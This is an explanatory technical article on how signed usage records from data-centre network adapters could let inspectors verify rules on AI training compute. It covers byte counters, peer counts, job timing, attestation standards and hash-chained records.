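# Attested usage records from network adapters for verifying AI compute

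## Proving how AI chips are used without showing the work

An attested usage record is a short, digitally signed summary of the traffic through one server's network connection during a fixed period. It lists how many bytes the server sent and received, how many other machines took part and how long a job ran. A network adapter inside the server would produce these records automatically, and an outside inspector would use them to check rules on artificial intelligence (AI) computing. The inspector would receive totals but not the AI models, the data or the names of customers, which would stay with whoever runs the machines.

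Existing law provides no way to prove how AI chips are used without revealing the work. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, set similar reporting requirements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed both along with Britain's voluntary arrangements and found that all three depend on figures that developers report themselves. A government can at least penalise a domestic company that misreports, but it has far less power over a rival government, and much of the research on verification is aimed at that harder case.

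### Two parties with opposed needs

The operator runs the AI machines and wants to show that it follows the rules; many papers call it the "prover". The verifier is the regulator, auditor or treaty partner that checks. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compared this arrangement to nuclear inspection. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons-grade uranium if they run for longer in a different configuration, and international inspectors check which of the two a country is making. AI is harder to inspect in one respect, because a harmless model and a dangerous one can be trained on identical hardware and differ only in their code and data. The verifier would need that code and data to tell the models apart, but they are what the operator most wants to keep secret.

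That evidence includes the model's weights (the learned numbers, which are enough to copy it), training data, customers' requests and the methods that give a developer its lead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that in some futures governments will guard such material as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, plans for a state operator that colludes with its domestic companies to hide forbidden work, and for a verifier that is another such state and hopes to use the inspection equipment to steal secrets.

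Neither side needs perfect defences, because both have something to lose from exposure. Shavit treats the operator as a "covert adversary", a party that will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. Cankaya, drawing on the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, says cheating is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose fifty times as much from exposure as it would gain from a secret training run, a check that catches one violation in forty is enough. Deterrence is weaker when a cheater can blame a malfunction. A mismatch in the evidence doesn't show whether the cause was fraud, a flipped bit or a software fault, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how they will investigate one.

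*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the verifier's task into declared and undeclared computing. For declared work, the verifier must confirm that the operator did what it reported and that the work meets the rules. For undeclared work, the verifier must account for all the capacity of known data centres and rule out hidden ones. Usage records help mostly with known data centres. A secret facility would send no records, so the verifier would need other methods to find it, such as tracking chip sales.

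### A server and its networks

Server 17 is one of 512 identical servers in a hypothetical hall. It holds eight accelerators, the specialised chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI. They can be used for training, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's weights over a large body of data, or for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The biggest training runs need far more accelerators than one such hall holds. Frontier runs usually use more than 100,000, according to O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

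Server 17 is part of two networks. The scale-up network uses very fast links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, to join the accelerators inside a server or, in newer designs, a rack. The scale-out network joins server 17 to other servers through its network adapters. For the H100, a common NVIDIA accelerator, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives about 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 over the connection that leads towards the wider network. The adapters are on the slower side, so data that the eight accelerators exchange over NVLink never reaches them.

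Engineers also sort traffic by where it is going. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* defines north-south traffic as what passes between a data centre and the outside world, and east-west traffic as what passes between machines inside it. For example, server 17's reply to a customer's question is north-south traffic, while the training updates it swaps with server 18 are east-west.

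A data processing unit (DPU) is a network adapter with its own processor, memory and firmware (the built-in software that runs a device). *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) describes DPU processor cores as generally cheaper and weaker than the server's, and reports that DPU throughput is often 100 to 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA, which makes the BlueField line of DPUs, describes them as running in their own protected domain, isolated from the server's main system. This isolation is useful to a verifier because, if it holds, software running on the server cannot rewrite the adapter's counters.

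But one server may have several adapters. In a recent NVIDIA design, the DPU manages more adapters, called SuperNICs, for the east-west network between accelerators. A record meant to cover all of server 17's outside traffic would have to include data from every adapter.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A verifier who receives a total needs to know which device produced it and whether anyone has changed it since. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from any amount of data. The same data always give the same hash, even a small change gives a different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. To create a digital signature, the device combines the hash of a record with a secret key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this device signed exactly this record.

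An adapter running doctored firmware could sign false totals, so a valid signature does not guarantee a true number. Attestation, a signed statement from a device about its identity and the firmware it is running, addresses part of this problem. Typically the hardware hashes the firmware as it loads and signs the result, and the verifier compares that hash with the hash of a version both parties have approved. Petrie and Aarne describe much the same procedure for processors and accelerators, whose built-in keys can sign a record of the software initially loaded on them. Attestation depends on the root of trust, the small part of the device that holds the secret key, because anyone who extracts the key can forge records.

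### Three rules that totals might serve

Suppose the operator declares that all 512 servers do only inference, and a treaty forbids large training runs on them (the no-training rule). Training and inference differ physically in how much the chips must communicate. Large-scale training links thousands of accelerators that must keep exchanging updates, while inference, as Scher and Thiergart point out, runs efficiently on groups of dozens to low hundreds, with little more than text passing between groups. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) observes that many proposed regulations implicitly depend on being able to recognise training. Experiments are needed to show whether byte totals are enough to do so.

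A cluster-size cap limits how many machines may work together, for example to 16 servers or 128 accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such caps could restrict high-risk training while leaving smaller training jobs and inference alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that operators who can prove their devices form only small clusters, with limited bandwidth to the outside, might avoid closer scrutiny of what they run. These caps are vulnerable to progress in distributed training, which makes scattered clusters work as one. Scher and Thiergart worry that this progress could allow many small sites that each look compliant to commit a large violation together.

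A machine-hour cap limits the total work on a single job, where one machine-hour is one server in use for one hour. Shavit listed total chip-hours among the quantities that a training rule could use. If each accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million accelerator-hours. That is about 870,000 machine-hours on servers like server 17, or about 36 days on a thousand of them. Faster chips would do the same work in fewer hours, so a machine-hour cap has to specify the hardware and be revised as hardware improves.

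All of these rules concern quantity, and Cankaya doubts that quantities are enough. Cankaya's own example treaty includes rules that keep a model's written reasoning open to monitoring, require approval of every AI system before it is deployed, and ban particular uses such as fraud. Totals give almost no evidence of whether an operator has complied with any of these, so Cankaya asks for evidence that identifies every individual workload. The objection looks decisive for rules about content, but less clearly so for rules about quantity, where much depends on how far an operator can disguise the totals and how much it would lose by doing so.

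### From chip logs to adapter records

Shavit's 2023 design put the log on the accelerator. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot came from a declared run. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up an unlisted stock. Later proposals also used a device that logs a little of its own activity, with hardware attesting to the firmware that does the logging. The snapshots are richer evidence than any traffic total, but they need new firmware on the accelerators and a safe way of handling the weights, which are the operator's most valuable secret.

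In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, discussed a restriction called "Fixed Set". As Scher and Thiergart summarise it, manufacturers would build chips with fast connections to only a small, fixed group of other chips, perhaps 128, making them hard to use for training large models. Scher and Thiergart proposed putting the limit in the network equipment, where inspectors and cameras could confirm it on existing hardware without reading any code. They conceded that a strict limit might also block permitted work that needs high bandwidth, such as inference on images or video.

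The same report describes a low-detail registry, closer to a usage record, in which the operator lists each workload, its size, and whether it was training or inference. Scher and Thiergart did not think the registry offered strong guarantees, because an operator could probably falsify it along with the chip measurements meant to back it up, or split one large job into several small entries.

In 2025, researchers proposed ways to make such figures harder to fake. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers, proposed verifiable measurements of properties such as workload size or hours of operation. They listed network cards and switches among the hardware that might supply these measurements. Petrie and Aarne named the network adapter as a strong candidate for a monitor that checks on the spot whether a rule is met and, if it is, signs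 a certificate. An attested usage record combines the two ideas, but contains signed totals instead of a certificate.

The case for using the network adapter rests partly on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Ansari rates counting operations on the accelerator itself as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years for wide deployment. Cloud companies already collect data on chip-hours, network layout and bandwidth use for billing and for running their services, but a distrustful outsider has no reason to believe those records.

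As of December 2026, no complete system of attested DPU records is known to have been published or built, but parts of one exist. Tech Field Day, which hosts technical presentations by vendors, describes a BlueField DPU that streams details of every packet to a collector, though the collector belongs to the operator's own organisation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device that hashes all traffic at the edge of a data centre, and estimates that a demonstration model would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a facility's power use instead of network data. Its method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, but on simulated data. The case for adapter records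 therefore has to be put together from proposals, partial prototypes and measurements made for other purposes.

### A sample record

The invented record below covers one hour in which server 17 answers text requests. We assume the DPU can count everything that enters or leaves the server.

| Field | Sample value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | DPU 17, public key ending 7F3A | Ties the record to one device |
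| Firmware | Hash 9C41…E0 | Identifies the software that did the counting |
| Period | Record 8,112: 1 December 2026, 14:00 to 15:00 UTC | Fixes the time and exposes missing records |
| Bytes | 14.4 GB sent, 3.0 GB received | No-training rule |
| Peers | 3 | Cluster-size cap |
| Job time | Job J-2291, 60 minutes | Machine-hour cap |
| Signature | Computed over the six fields above | Reveals any later change |

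The byte count is an estimate. Cankaya and colleagues put the packaging around each token (a word or piece of a word) in a streamed reply at about 200 bytes. If server 17 produces 20,000 tokens a second, it sends 4 megabytes a second, or 14.4 gigabytes in the hour. A 400-gigabit connection could carry 180 terabytes in that time, so the server is using less than 0.01 per cent of its capacity. The three peers (devices that exchanged traffic with the adapter) are a gateway to the outside world, a storage server and the machine that assigns jobs.

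The adapter can measure bytes and peers itself, but the operator has to supply the job label, such as J-2291. To enforce a machine-hour cap, the verifier would add up the job times in all records with the same label. An operator that split one large job evenly across ten labels would reduce each sum to a tenth of the job's true total.

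## What a network adapter can count

The sample record assumed that one DPU could count everything entering or leaving server 17. This is nearly true for bytes, because adapters already count them in hardware. The number of peers is less certain, because it depends on how the adapter tells one device from another. Job time is even less certain, because network packets don't mark when a job begins or ends. Wiring also limits what the DPU can count, since most traffic between accelerators in NVIDIA's current racks doesn't pass through the DPU.

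### From packets to byte totals

Data crosses a network in packets, usually between 64 and about 9,000 bytes long, with headers that give the sender's and receiver's addresses. A 400-gigabit link full of 1,500-byte packets carries 33 million a second, or one every 30 nanoseconds. A DPU's processor cores would struggle to inspect them all, but in most DPUs they don't have to. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* classes these devices as "off-path", meaning that the cores sit beside the route between network and server, and forwarding hardware can send packets past them. That hardware can also do the counting, so the cores only need to read the counters at the start and end of each period and subtract.

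The Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* (2023) lists what NVIDIA's adapters count. Physical-port counters cover the traffic that crosses the network cable. Virtual-port counters cover one user's share when several virtual machines use the same adapter. Another group is kept by the driver, the server software that controls the adapter. A verifier should prefer the physical-port counters because the operator can alter the driver, and because the driver's ordinary counters leave out some packets that the hardware counts, such as those that a filtering program sends straight back to the network.

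NVIDIA's count of bytes received at the physical port includes each packet's Ethernet header and checksum, which together take 18 bytes. That is 28 per cent of a 64-byte packet but less than half a per cent of a 4,096-byte one. The Linux kernel documentation specifies this only for received bytes, so anyone comparing one server's sent total with another's received total needs to check that both include the header and checksum or both exclude them. Lost packets also make the totals differ, because the sender counts both the lost packet and its retransmission.

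Traffic can also pass through an adapter without reaching the cable. Two virtual machines on server 17 could exchange data through the adapter's internal switch, and NVIDIA's adapters count this loopback traffic separately. A record should include it only if the record is meant to cover everything the adapter handles, rather than just what leaves the server.

A port total shows that 14.4 gigabytes left server 17 but not where they went. The adapter needs per-flow counters to record that. A flow is a set of packets with the same source and destination addresses, protocol and port numbers. The forwarding hardware matches each packet against a table of rules and adds the packet's size to the counter for the matching rule. Packets that match no specific rule need a catch-all counter, or the flow totals will add up to less than the port total. Comparing the sum of the flow totals with the port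 total is a simple check that the table is complete.

### Remote direct memory access

In ordinary networking, the server's operating system copies data out of a program's memory, prepares it for sending and passes it to the adapter. AI clusters often use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead, which leaves the main processor out of the transfer:

1. A program registers a region of memory with the adapter.
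2. It puts a short request in a queue, giving the location and length of the data.
3. The adapter fetches the data, builds the packets and sends them.
4. The adapter at the other end writes the data directly into registered memory on the receiving machine.

Network adapters can read and write accelerator memory directly, so a training update can travel between accelerators in different servers without either server's main processor handling it. A monitoring program in the operating system could miss the whole transfer. The adapters move the data and can count every byte, which is one of the better reasons to put the counter in them.

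NVIDIA's ordinary virtual-port counters exclude RDMA traffic, which has its own counters. A record built only from the ordinary counters could make a server in a distributed training run look almost idle. The physical-port total includes both kinds of traffic, so it avoids this mistake.

Each reliable RDMA connection joins a pair of queues at one end to a pair at the other, and its packets carry the number of the destination queue, so hardware could keep a traffic total for each connection. This detail adds little to a usage record, because one program may open many connections to the same machine and the verifier needs only the total for that machine.

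### Width, overflow and reset

Network speeds are in bits per second and counters are usually in bytes, so a 400-gigabit link carries at most 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. A counter of fixed width returns to zero when it passes its maximum. At full speed:

- a 32-bit counter fills in 2^32 ÷ (50 × 10^9) ≈ 0.086 seconds;
- a 64-bit counter fills in 2^64 ÷ (50 × 10^9) ≈ 3.7 × 10^8 seconds, or about 11.7 years.

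A 32-bit byte counter is too small for hourly records. Server 17's 14.4 gigabytes would make it wrap around to zero three times and finish at about 1.5 gigabytes, and a much busier server could give the same reading. A 64-bit counter should not reach its maximum during the working life of most adapters, even at 800 gigabits a second. The Linux kernel documentation lists NVIDIA's counters but does not give their widths or their rules for resetting, so a verifier would have to get both from the manufacturer and test them.

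Resets are the larger practical problem. Suppose a restart at 14:50 clears server 17's counter, which then reaches 2.4 gigabytes by 15:00. A record based on that reading would omit the 12 gigabytes sent before the restart. The record format could include a restart number that only increases, and the DPU could save its totals to permanent memory every minute. A sudden loss of power would then leave at most a minute of traffic uncounted. That amount is negligible on an idle server but reaches 3 terabytes at full speed, so unexplained restarts would need investigation.

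Timing errors are easier to tolerate. If the DPU reads a counter one millisecond late at full speed, up to 50 megabytes shift between consecutive records, but their sum is still right.

### What counts as a peer

The adapter can count distinct addresses, but that count may not match the number of devices. Every Ethernet adapter has a hardware address, which routers replace with their own when they forward a packet, so all the machines beyond a router appear under the router's hardware address. Internet Protocol (IP) addresses normally survive routing inside a data centre, but software assigns them and can change them. A server with eight adapters may have eight addresses and be counted as eight peers. If a server answers thousands of customers through a gateway, its record shows a single peer for all of them.

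Cryptographic keys identify devices more reliably than addresses do because they are much harder to fake. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each monitoring device has its own key pair, and the operator declares in advance which devices may communicate. The sending device encrypts its traffic with a session key and gives that key only to the approved recipients. The number of peers is then the number of devices that can decrypt the traffic. This count would still be too low if an approved device passed the data on to others.

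An adapter's count of its peers, even if accurate, can be far smaller than the number of machines in the cluster. Servers often combine training updates by passing them around a ring, in which each server exchanges data with only two neighbours, however many servers take part. Some network switches also add up updates from many servers and return the result, so an adapter might record one busy peer, the switch, during a run that involves thousands of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne would require these switches to carry the same monitoring equipment as the servers. To check a cap of 16 servers, the verifier would have to work out the cluster's size by combining many adapters' records, because no single record contains it.

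A count of peers also needs a rule for how much contact makes a machine a peer. Servers routinely exchange small amounts of data with machines that assign addresses, keep time or monitor faults. Counting all of these would inflate the total, so the parties would probably want a minimum, such as one megabyte an hour. An operator could then keep its traffic with each of many machines below the minimum, but a low enough minimum would make that traffic too slow to be useful for training.

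### When a job starts and stops

A workable definition of job duration is the time a job holds a server, from assignment to release, including pauses. The adapter cannot measure this alone and has to rely on the operator's scheduler, the assignment of servers to customers, or gaps in the traffic.

The scheduler is the software that assigns servers to jobs, so its timing is precise. But the operator controls it and can easily disguise the splitting of one job across several labels. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer could present one large training run as a series of unrelated runs by saving the model at the end of each stage and loading it at the start of the next.

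A cloud company also knows when each customer, or "tenant", receives and returns a server. NVIDIA designed its BlueField-4 DPU to set up servers and load their operating systems over the network before the tenant's software starts, so the DPU could log the handover without relying on that software. But these handovers often don't match individual jobs. A tenant may run hundreds of small jobs in a year, and a developer that owns its data centre is effectively one permanent tenant. A large job could also be spread over several customer accounts.

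An adapter could use gaps in traffic to mark where jobs end without anyone's cooperation, but real jobs stop too often for this to work well. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model used 16,000 accelerators and, according to figures that Petrie and Aarne cite, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours on average. On servers with eight accelerators, the run would have taken about 2.6 million machine-hours. If every interruption left a gap long enough to end a job, the records would show 467 jobs averaging about 5,600 machine-hours each, and none would exceed a cap of 100,000 machine-hours per job. Ignoring gaps shorter than a day would rejoin the pieces, but it would also merge unrelated jobs that ran less than a day apart.

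Adding up all the time that servers were in use, without separating jobs, doesn't work for server 17's hall. Its 512 servers would pass the 870,000 machine-hours needed for the European threshold in about 71 days of continuous use, whatever they were doing.

Petrie and Aarne propose a more ambitious alternative that follows the data instead of the label. Each monitoring device keeps a list of how many operations each accelerator that contributed to its data has performed, and sends this list along with any data it passes on. The receiving device merges the list into its own, keeping the highest figure for each accelerator so that it counts no work twice. Data from outside, such as a saved model, would need an auditor's explanation or a long delay before use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes. This method would define a job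 much better, but it needs a count of operations from each accelerator, which byte counters cannot supply.

### Traffic that bypasses the DPU

Data centre networks have levels, from the accelerator to the server, the rack, groups of racks and the edge of the building. Cankaya notes that monitoring all the links at one level captures traffic at that level and traffic heading higher, but can miss traffic that stays below. A network adapter misses traffic on the scale-up network.

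NVIDIA now sells the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators in 18 trays. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 144 ConnectX-9 adapters and 18 BlueField-4 DPUs for the rack, or eight adapters and one DPU for each tray of four accelerators. The ConnectX-9 adapters carry the east-west traffic between accelerators. The DPU's connection is for north-south traffic, and NVIDIA presents it as an advantage that east-west traffic does not have to pass through that connection.

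The table compares this rack with its predecessor, the GB300 NVL72. It combines NVIDIA's current specifications with figures for the older rack from NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* and *System Hardware & Components*. The adapter and DPU rows show each tray's bandwidth divided by its four accelerators.

| Bandwidth per accelerator, both directions together | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
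|---|---|---|
| NVLink, inside the rack | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| ConnectX adapters, east-west | 0.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| BlueField DPU, north-south | 0.025 TB/s | 0.05 TB/s |

In both generations, the DPU accounts for one ninth of the total bandwidth it shares with the ConnectX adapters. In the newer rack, NVLink has 60 times the bandwidth of the DPU and 7.5 times that of the ConnectX adapters. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives a higher NVLink figure of 3.6 terabytes a second, which would make both ratios larger.

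Smaller machines, such as the DGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight accelerators like server 17, also separate compute traffic from storage and management traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the NVL8's ConnectX-9 adapters connect to one network for computing, and its DPU connects to another for storage and management. A record from the DPU alone would therefore miss the compute traffic, which matters most for the no-training rule.

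The DPU may still be able to report that traffic, because it manages the ConnectX-9 adapters over direct connections that bypass the server's main processor. NVIDIA calls this system BlueField Astra and describes it as control over all the tray's network traffic, though the data still flows through the ConnectX-9 adapters. A usage record could combine the DPU's own counters with readings from the eight adapters, if the verifier trusts the firmware on all nine devices.

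Other designs do put a monitor in the path. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a deployment that treats the server as untrusted and sends all its workload traffic, including RDMA, through a routing service on a BlueField-3 DPU. The guide's example has only two such servers, each with one DPU. Oracle builds a network chip with one part for the customer and another under Oracle's control, and outgoing packets pass through both. The chip runs at 400 to 800 gigabits a second, but Oracle's description does not specify whether traffic between accelerators in a large cluster takes that route.

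Network adapters do not measure how much arithmetic the accelerators perform. All 72 accelerators in a Vera Rubin rack can work on one model over NVLink, and the adapters would carry little more than the training data and saved copies of the model. NVIDIA rates the rack at 1.26 × 10^18 operations per second for training with 8-bit numbers. If it sustained 40 per cent of that, it would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 230 days. That is slow by the standards of frontier developers, but low east-west traffic still does not rule out a legally significant training run.

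Data can also avoid being counted by travelling over the management network, which data centres use to restart machines and diagnose faults. This network usually has its own ports and cables. In NVIDIA's deployment guide, the DPU's management link runs at one gigabit a second, or 450 gigabytes an hour, about 31 times what server 17 sent in the sample record. That is far too slow for most distributed training, but the link could carry the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters at two bytes each, in less than two hours.

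Companies and researchers classify storage traffic differently. Cankaya treats it as east-west because it stays inside the data centre, while NVIDIA puts access to outside storage on the north-south network with the DPU. Some data centres give storage its own switches, and in others it shares switches with other traffic. A record format would have to specify which ports it covers, because "north-south bytes" could include or exclude every saved copy of a model.

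### The case for modifying the adapter

Commercial products already collect much of the data that a usage record needs. NVIDIA's DOCA Telemetry sends data on network traffic and device health from the DPU to the operator's monitoring systems. Another NVIDIA service, Argus, examines the server's memory from the DPU to detect intrusions. When it finds a reverse shell (a connection that lets an intruder control a machine remotely), it reports the addresses at both ends and the number of bytes transferred. It can also report hashes of running programs, but most operators would not want to show a rival government nearly that much. A verifier would need much less data, but the operator must not be able to alter it.

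Petrie and Aarne considered where to put a monitor for that purpose and judged the network adapter "the most promising component that third parties could modify". They want a small, open processor on the data path to and from the accelerator, where it can check that rules are followed and, if necessary, block traffic. Modern adapters already have programmable processors and encryption hardware. They are simpler than a server's main processor, so they give attackers fewer ways in, and operators can replace them without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon installs its own adapters in NVL72 racks, and its Nitro system already uses the adapter as a security boundary between customers.

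The main alternative they discuss is the server management module, a plug-in card that controls power, monitors hardware and handles some security functions. It would be easier to replace because the accelerators' performance depends on it much less, and it already has access to power readings. But it is off the main data path, so it would have to rely on other components for its information, and an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. The adapter is the stronger candidate for recording network traffic because it handles the packets itself.

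Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that large cloud companies have their own network protocols and custom hardware, which would be possible but expensive to replace. Because a fault in the adapter could slow every job, its manufacturer and the data centre would have to cooperate closely. If little cooperation is likely, Petrie and Aarne recommend working on less disruptive components and accepting weaker security. They also expect an adapter-based monitor to need upgrades as networks get faster.

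A monitor of this kind is most reliable when it sits on the only route into the accelerator, but in an NVL72 rack data can also reach the accelerator over NVLink, bypassing the network adapter. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the adapter could also read the accelerator's memory directly and recompute a sample of its results. But an attacker might falsify those reads in transit, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects data from other parts of the server, blocked such access when they wrote in 2025. Reading memory would also give the monitor access to model weights, which a summary of traffic is meant to avoid.

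They estimate two to four person-years to assess existing adapters and other processors, and 10 to 40 to design a trustworthy new one. The full programme, including tamper-evident enclosures and automated checks, would cost between $10 million and $100 million. If it proved easy to fit to existing hardware, deployment could take two to four years. A usage record requires much less of the adapter, because the byte counters already exist and the adapter doesn't have to block traffic or interpret a computation. Most of the new work would be collecting totals from every adapter in a server and protecting those totals from the operator.

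## How a usage record is signed and checked

The operator owns both the adapter that counts server 17's traffic and every cable and disk between that adapter and the verifier, so a signing scheme has to let the verifier detect edited or missing records. Current DPUs can prove their identity and sign a statement about their firmware. No published system extends this to traffic counters, so this protocol combines existing standards with steps that a designer would have to add.

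### From power-on to a certified key

The protocol starts again each time the adapter powers on. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out a common first stage. The engine, DICE for short, is a small part of the root of trust that runs before the main firmware:

1. DICE reads a secret number that is unique to the device and that no other component can read.
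2. It hashes the first piece of firmware due to run.
3. It combines the secret and the hash in a one-way function to get a new value, the compound device identifier.
4. It blocks access to the secret until the next reset and passes the identifier to the firmware.

One formula DICE permits is identifier = HMAC(secret, H(firmware)), where H is a hash function and HMAC is a standard way of hashing data together with a key. The firmware can use the identifier to generate its signing keys. If the operator installs doctored firmware, DICE computes a different identifier, so that firmware cannot recover the old keys.

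Measured boot records a hash of whatever the device runs. Secure boot makes the device refuse any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. But it would accept every version the manufacturer ever signed, including one that does not count traffic, so a usage record needs measured boot as well.

DICE does not measure itself, so a manufacturer can update it without changing the identifier. The standard also allows the manufacturer or the device's owner to know the secret. A verifier would have to rule this out, since an operator who knew the secret could compute the keys derived from it.

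The verifier also needs evidence that a public key belongs to a genuine adapter. A certificate is a signed statement that it does, and a chain of certificates links the device's key to one the verifier already trusts. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six. The first three come with the device's software image, and NVIDIA writes the fourth into protected memory during production. The device creates the last two at every start-up. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and first firmware, and the other contains a hash of the firmware that stays running. The device signs its attestations with the private key that matches the public key in the sixth certificate.

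Usage records should probably have their own signing key, so that a fault in the record-keeping program does not expose the key used to attest the firmware. BlueField-3 has spare slots for customers' own certificate chains, and one of these might hold the usage-record key.

### What current adapters attest

Most adapters answer attestation requests through a protocol called SPDM. The current version is the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), published by DMTF, an industry standards association. The adapter and the requester agree on algorithms, then the adapter sends its certificates and signs a set of "measurements", which are hashes or raw values describing its state. DMTF defines measurement types for firmware, hardware settings, version numbers and debugging modes, but none for traffic counters. A manufacturer could still report counters through SPDM, because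 the standard allows data in a format the manufacturer defines.

NVIDIA does not appear to have used that room for traffic data. Its *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists eleven signed values: a firmware version, three firmware hashes, two hashes of rollback counters, four hashes of security settings and a device identifier. The rollback counters stop the device from loading old firmware and do not measure network traffic. The first entries in *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, NVIDIA's list for an adapter that carries traffic between accelerators, also cover firmware and its configuration.

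| Standard or product | What it covers | Traffic totals |
|---|---|---|
| DICE | Device secret and first firmware | No |
| SPDM 1.4 | Device identity, firmware and configuration | No standard type, but room for a manufacturer's own |
| BlueField-3 attestation | Eleven values for identity, firmware and settings | No |

NVIDIA publishes expected values for five of the eleven firmware measurements, and the verifier compares the signed values with them, as NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* explains. The other six differ from one device to the next, so an inspector would have to record them when the adapter goes into service and ask about any later change.

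NVIDIA supplies both the certificates and the expected firmware hashes, which may not satisfy a government that distrusts an American company. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party observing the manufacture of a purpose-built monitoring device publish its own table of device keys. Outsiders could then check that the tables agree.

The software that would produce the records leaves a larger gap. In the NVIDIA deployment that sends a server's traffic through a BlueField-3, extra services run as containers (packaged programs) on the DPU's processor cores. A record-keeping program could run there too, but none of the eleven measurements is described as covering containers. NVIDIA calls this setup "zero trust" because the server cannot reach the DPU's management functions, but the operator's administrators can reach them, since they set the DPU's management password and choose which services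 it runs. The design protects the DPU from a customer using the server, but a verifier needs protection from the operator.

One remedy is to build the record-keeping program into the measured firmware. Another is for the DPU to hash each program as it loads. SPDM has a measurement type for this. Its value starts as a string of zeros and changes with every addition: new value = H(old value ‖ added data), where H is a hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The final value depends on every program loaded and on the order in which they loaded.

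### The record as a formula

At the end of each period, the adapter builds record number n from its totals as follows:

- M(n) = D ‖ F ‖ r ‖ n ‖ T ‖ X ‖ h(n−1)
- h(n) = H(M(n))
- S(n) = Sign(k, M(n))

D identifies the adapter, F is the firmware hash, r is the restart number, and T gives the start and end times. X holds the totals for bytes, peers and job time. The last item, h(n−1), is the hash of the previous record. The adapter's secret key is k. The adapter sends M(n) with its signature S(n) and keeps h(n), the hash of the current record, to include in the next one.

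The operator can deliver the records itself, because it cannot change them without invalidating the signatures. It could inspect the records before releasing them, and the verifier would not need a live connection into the data centre. Petrie and Aarne also consider keeping logs on site, like an aeroplane's black box, or releasing them after a delay. The operator could still send the latest hash every day, which would prevent it from rewriting the stored records later.

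### What the verifier checks

The verifier carries out five checks:

1. It follows the certificates from the record key back to a root it trusts, and confirms that the adapter is one the operator declared.
2. It compares the attested firmware hash with the version that both parties approved.
3. It sends a random number. The adapter must sign that number together with its current firmware measurements, its latest record number and its latest hash.
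4. It checks each record's signature.
5. It checks that record numbers rise by one and that each record contains the hash of the one before.

The random number in the third check prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* calls for a new 32-byte number with every request. The standard exchange proves only that the firmware measurements are fresh, so the designer would have to add the record number and hash to it. Without them, an operator could withhold the most recent records, and the chain would seem to end earlier than it does.

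A record can pass all five checks and still be wrong, because a signature proves which device reported a number but not whether the number is right. Every signature would still be valid if a counter were faulty, a job label were false, a key were stolen or approved firmware had a flaw.

### A chain with two faults

Suppose the verifier has accepted record 8,112, whose shortened hash is 51D0. Server 17 then does a forbidden training run for two hours, sending 90 terabytes an hour, and goes back to serving customers. The operator withholds the first of the next three records and edits the second.

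| Record | Bytes sent, as signed | What the verifier receives | Previous hash inside the record | Record's own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,113 | 90 TB | Nothing | 51D0 | A27C |
| 8,114 | 90 TB | An edited copy showing 14.4 GB | A27C | 0B93 originally, F15A after the edit |
| 8,115 | 14.4 GB | The original | 0B93 | E648 |

The record numbers jump from 8,112 to 8,114, so the verifier knows one record is missing. The edited copy of record 8,114 fails the signature check because the adapter signed the original figure of 90 terabytes. Record 8,115 has a valid signature and also gives the previous record's hash as 0B93, but the edited copy hashes to F15A.

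The verifier can now demand the original records and check them, starting with the latest. Only the true record 8,114 will hash to 0B93. That record contains A27C, the hash of the true record 8,113, so the verifier can check that one too. If the operator says it has lost the records, the verifier cannot recover the totals from the hashes, and the parties need a rule for how to treat the missing hours.

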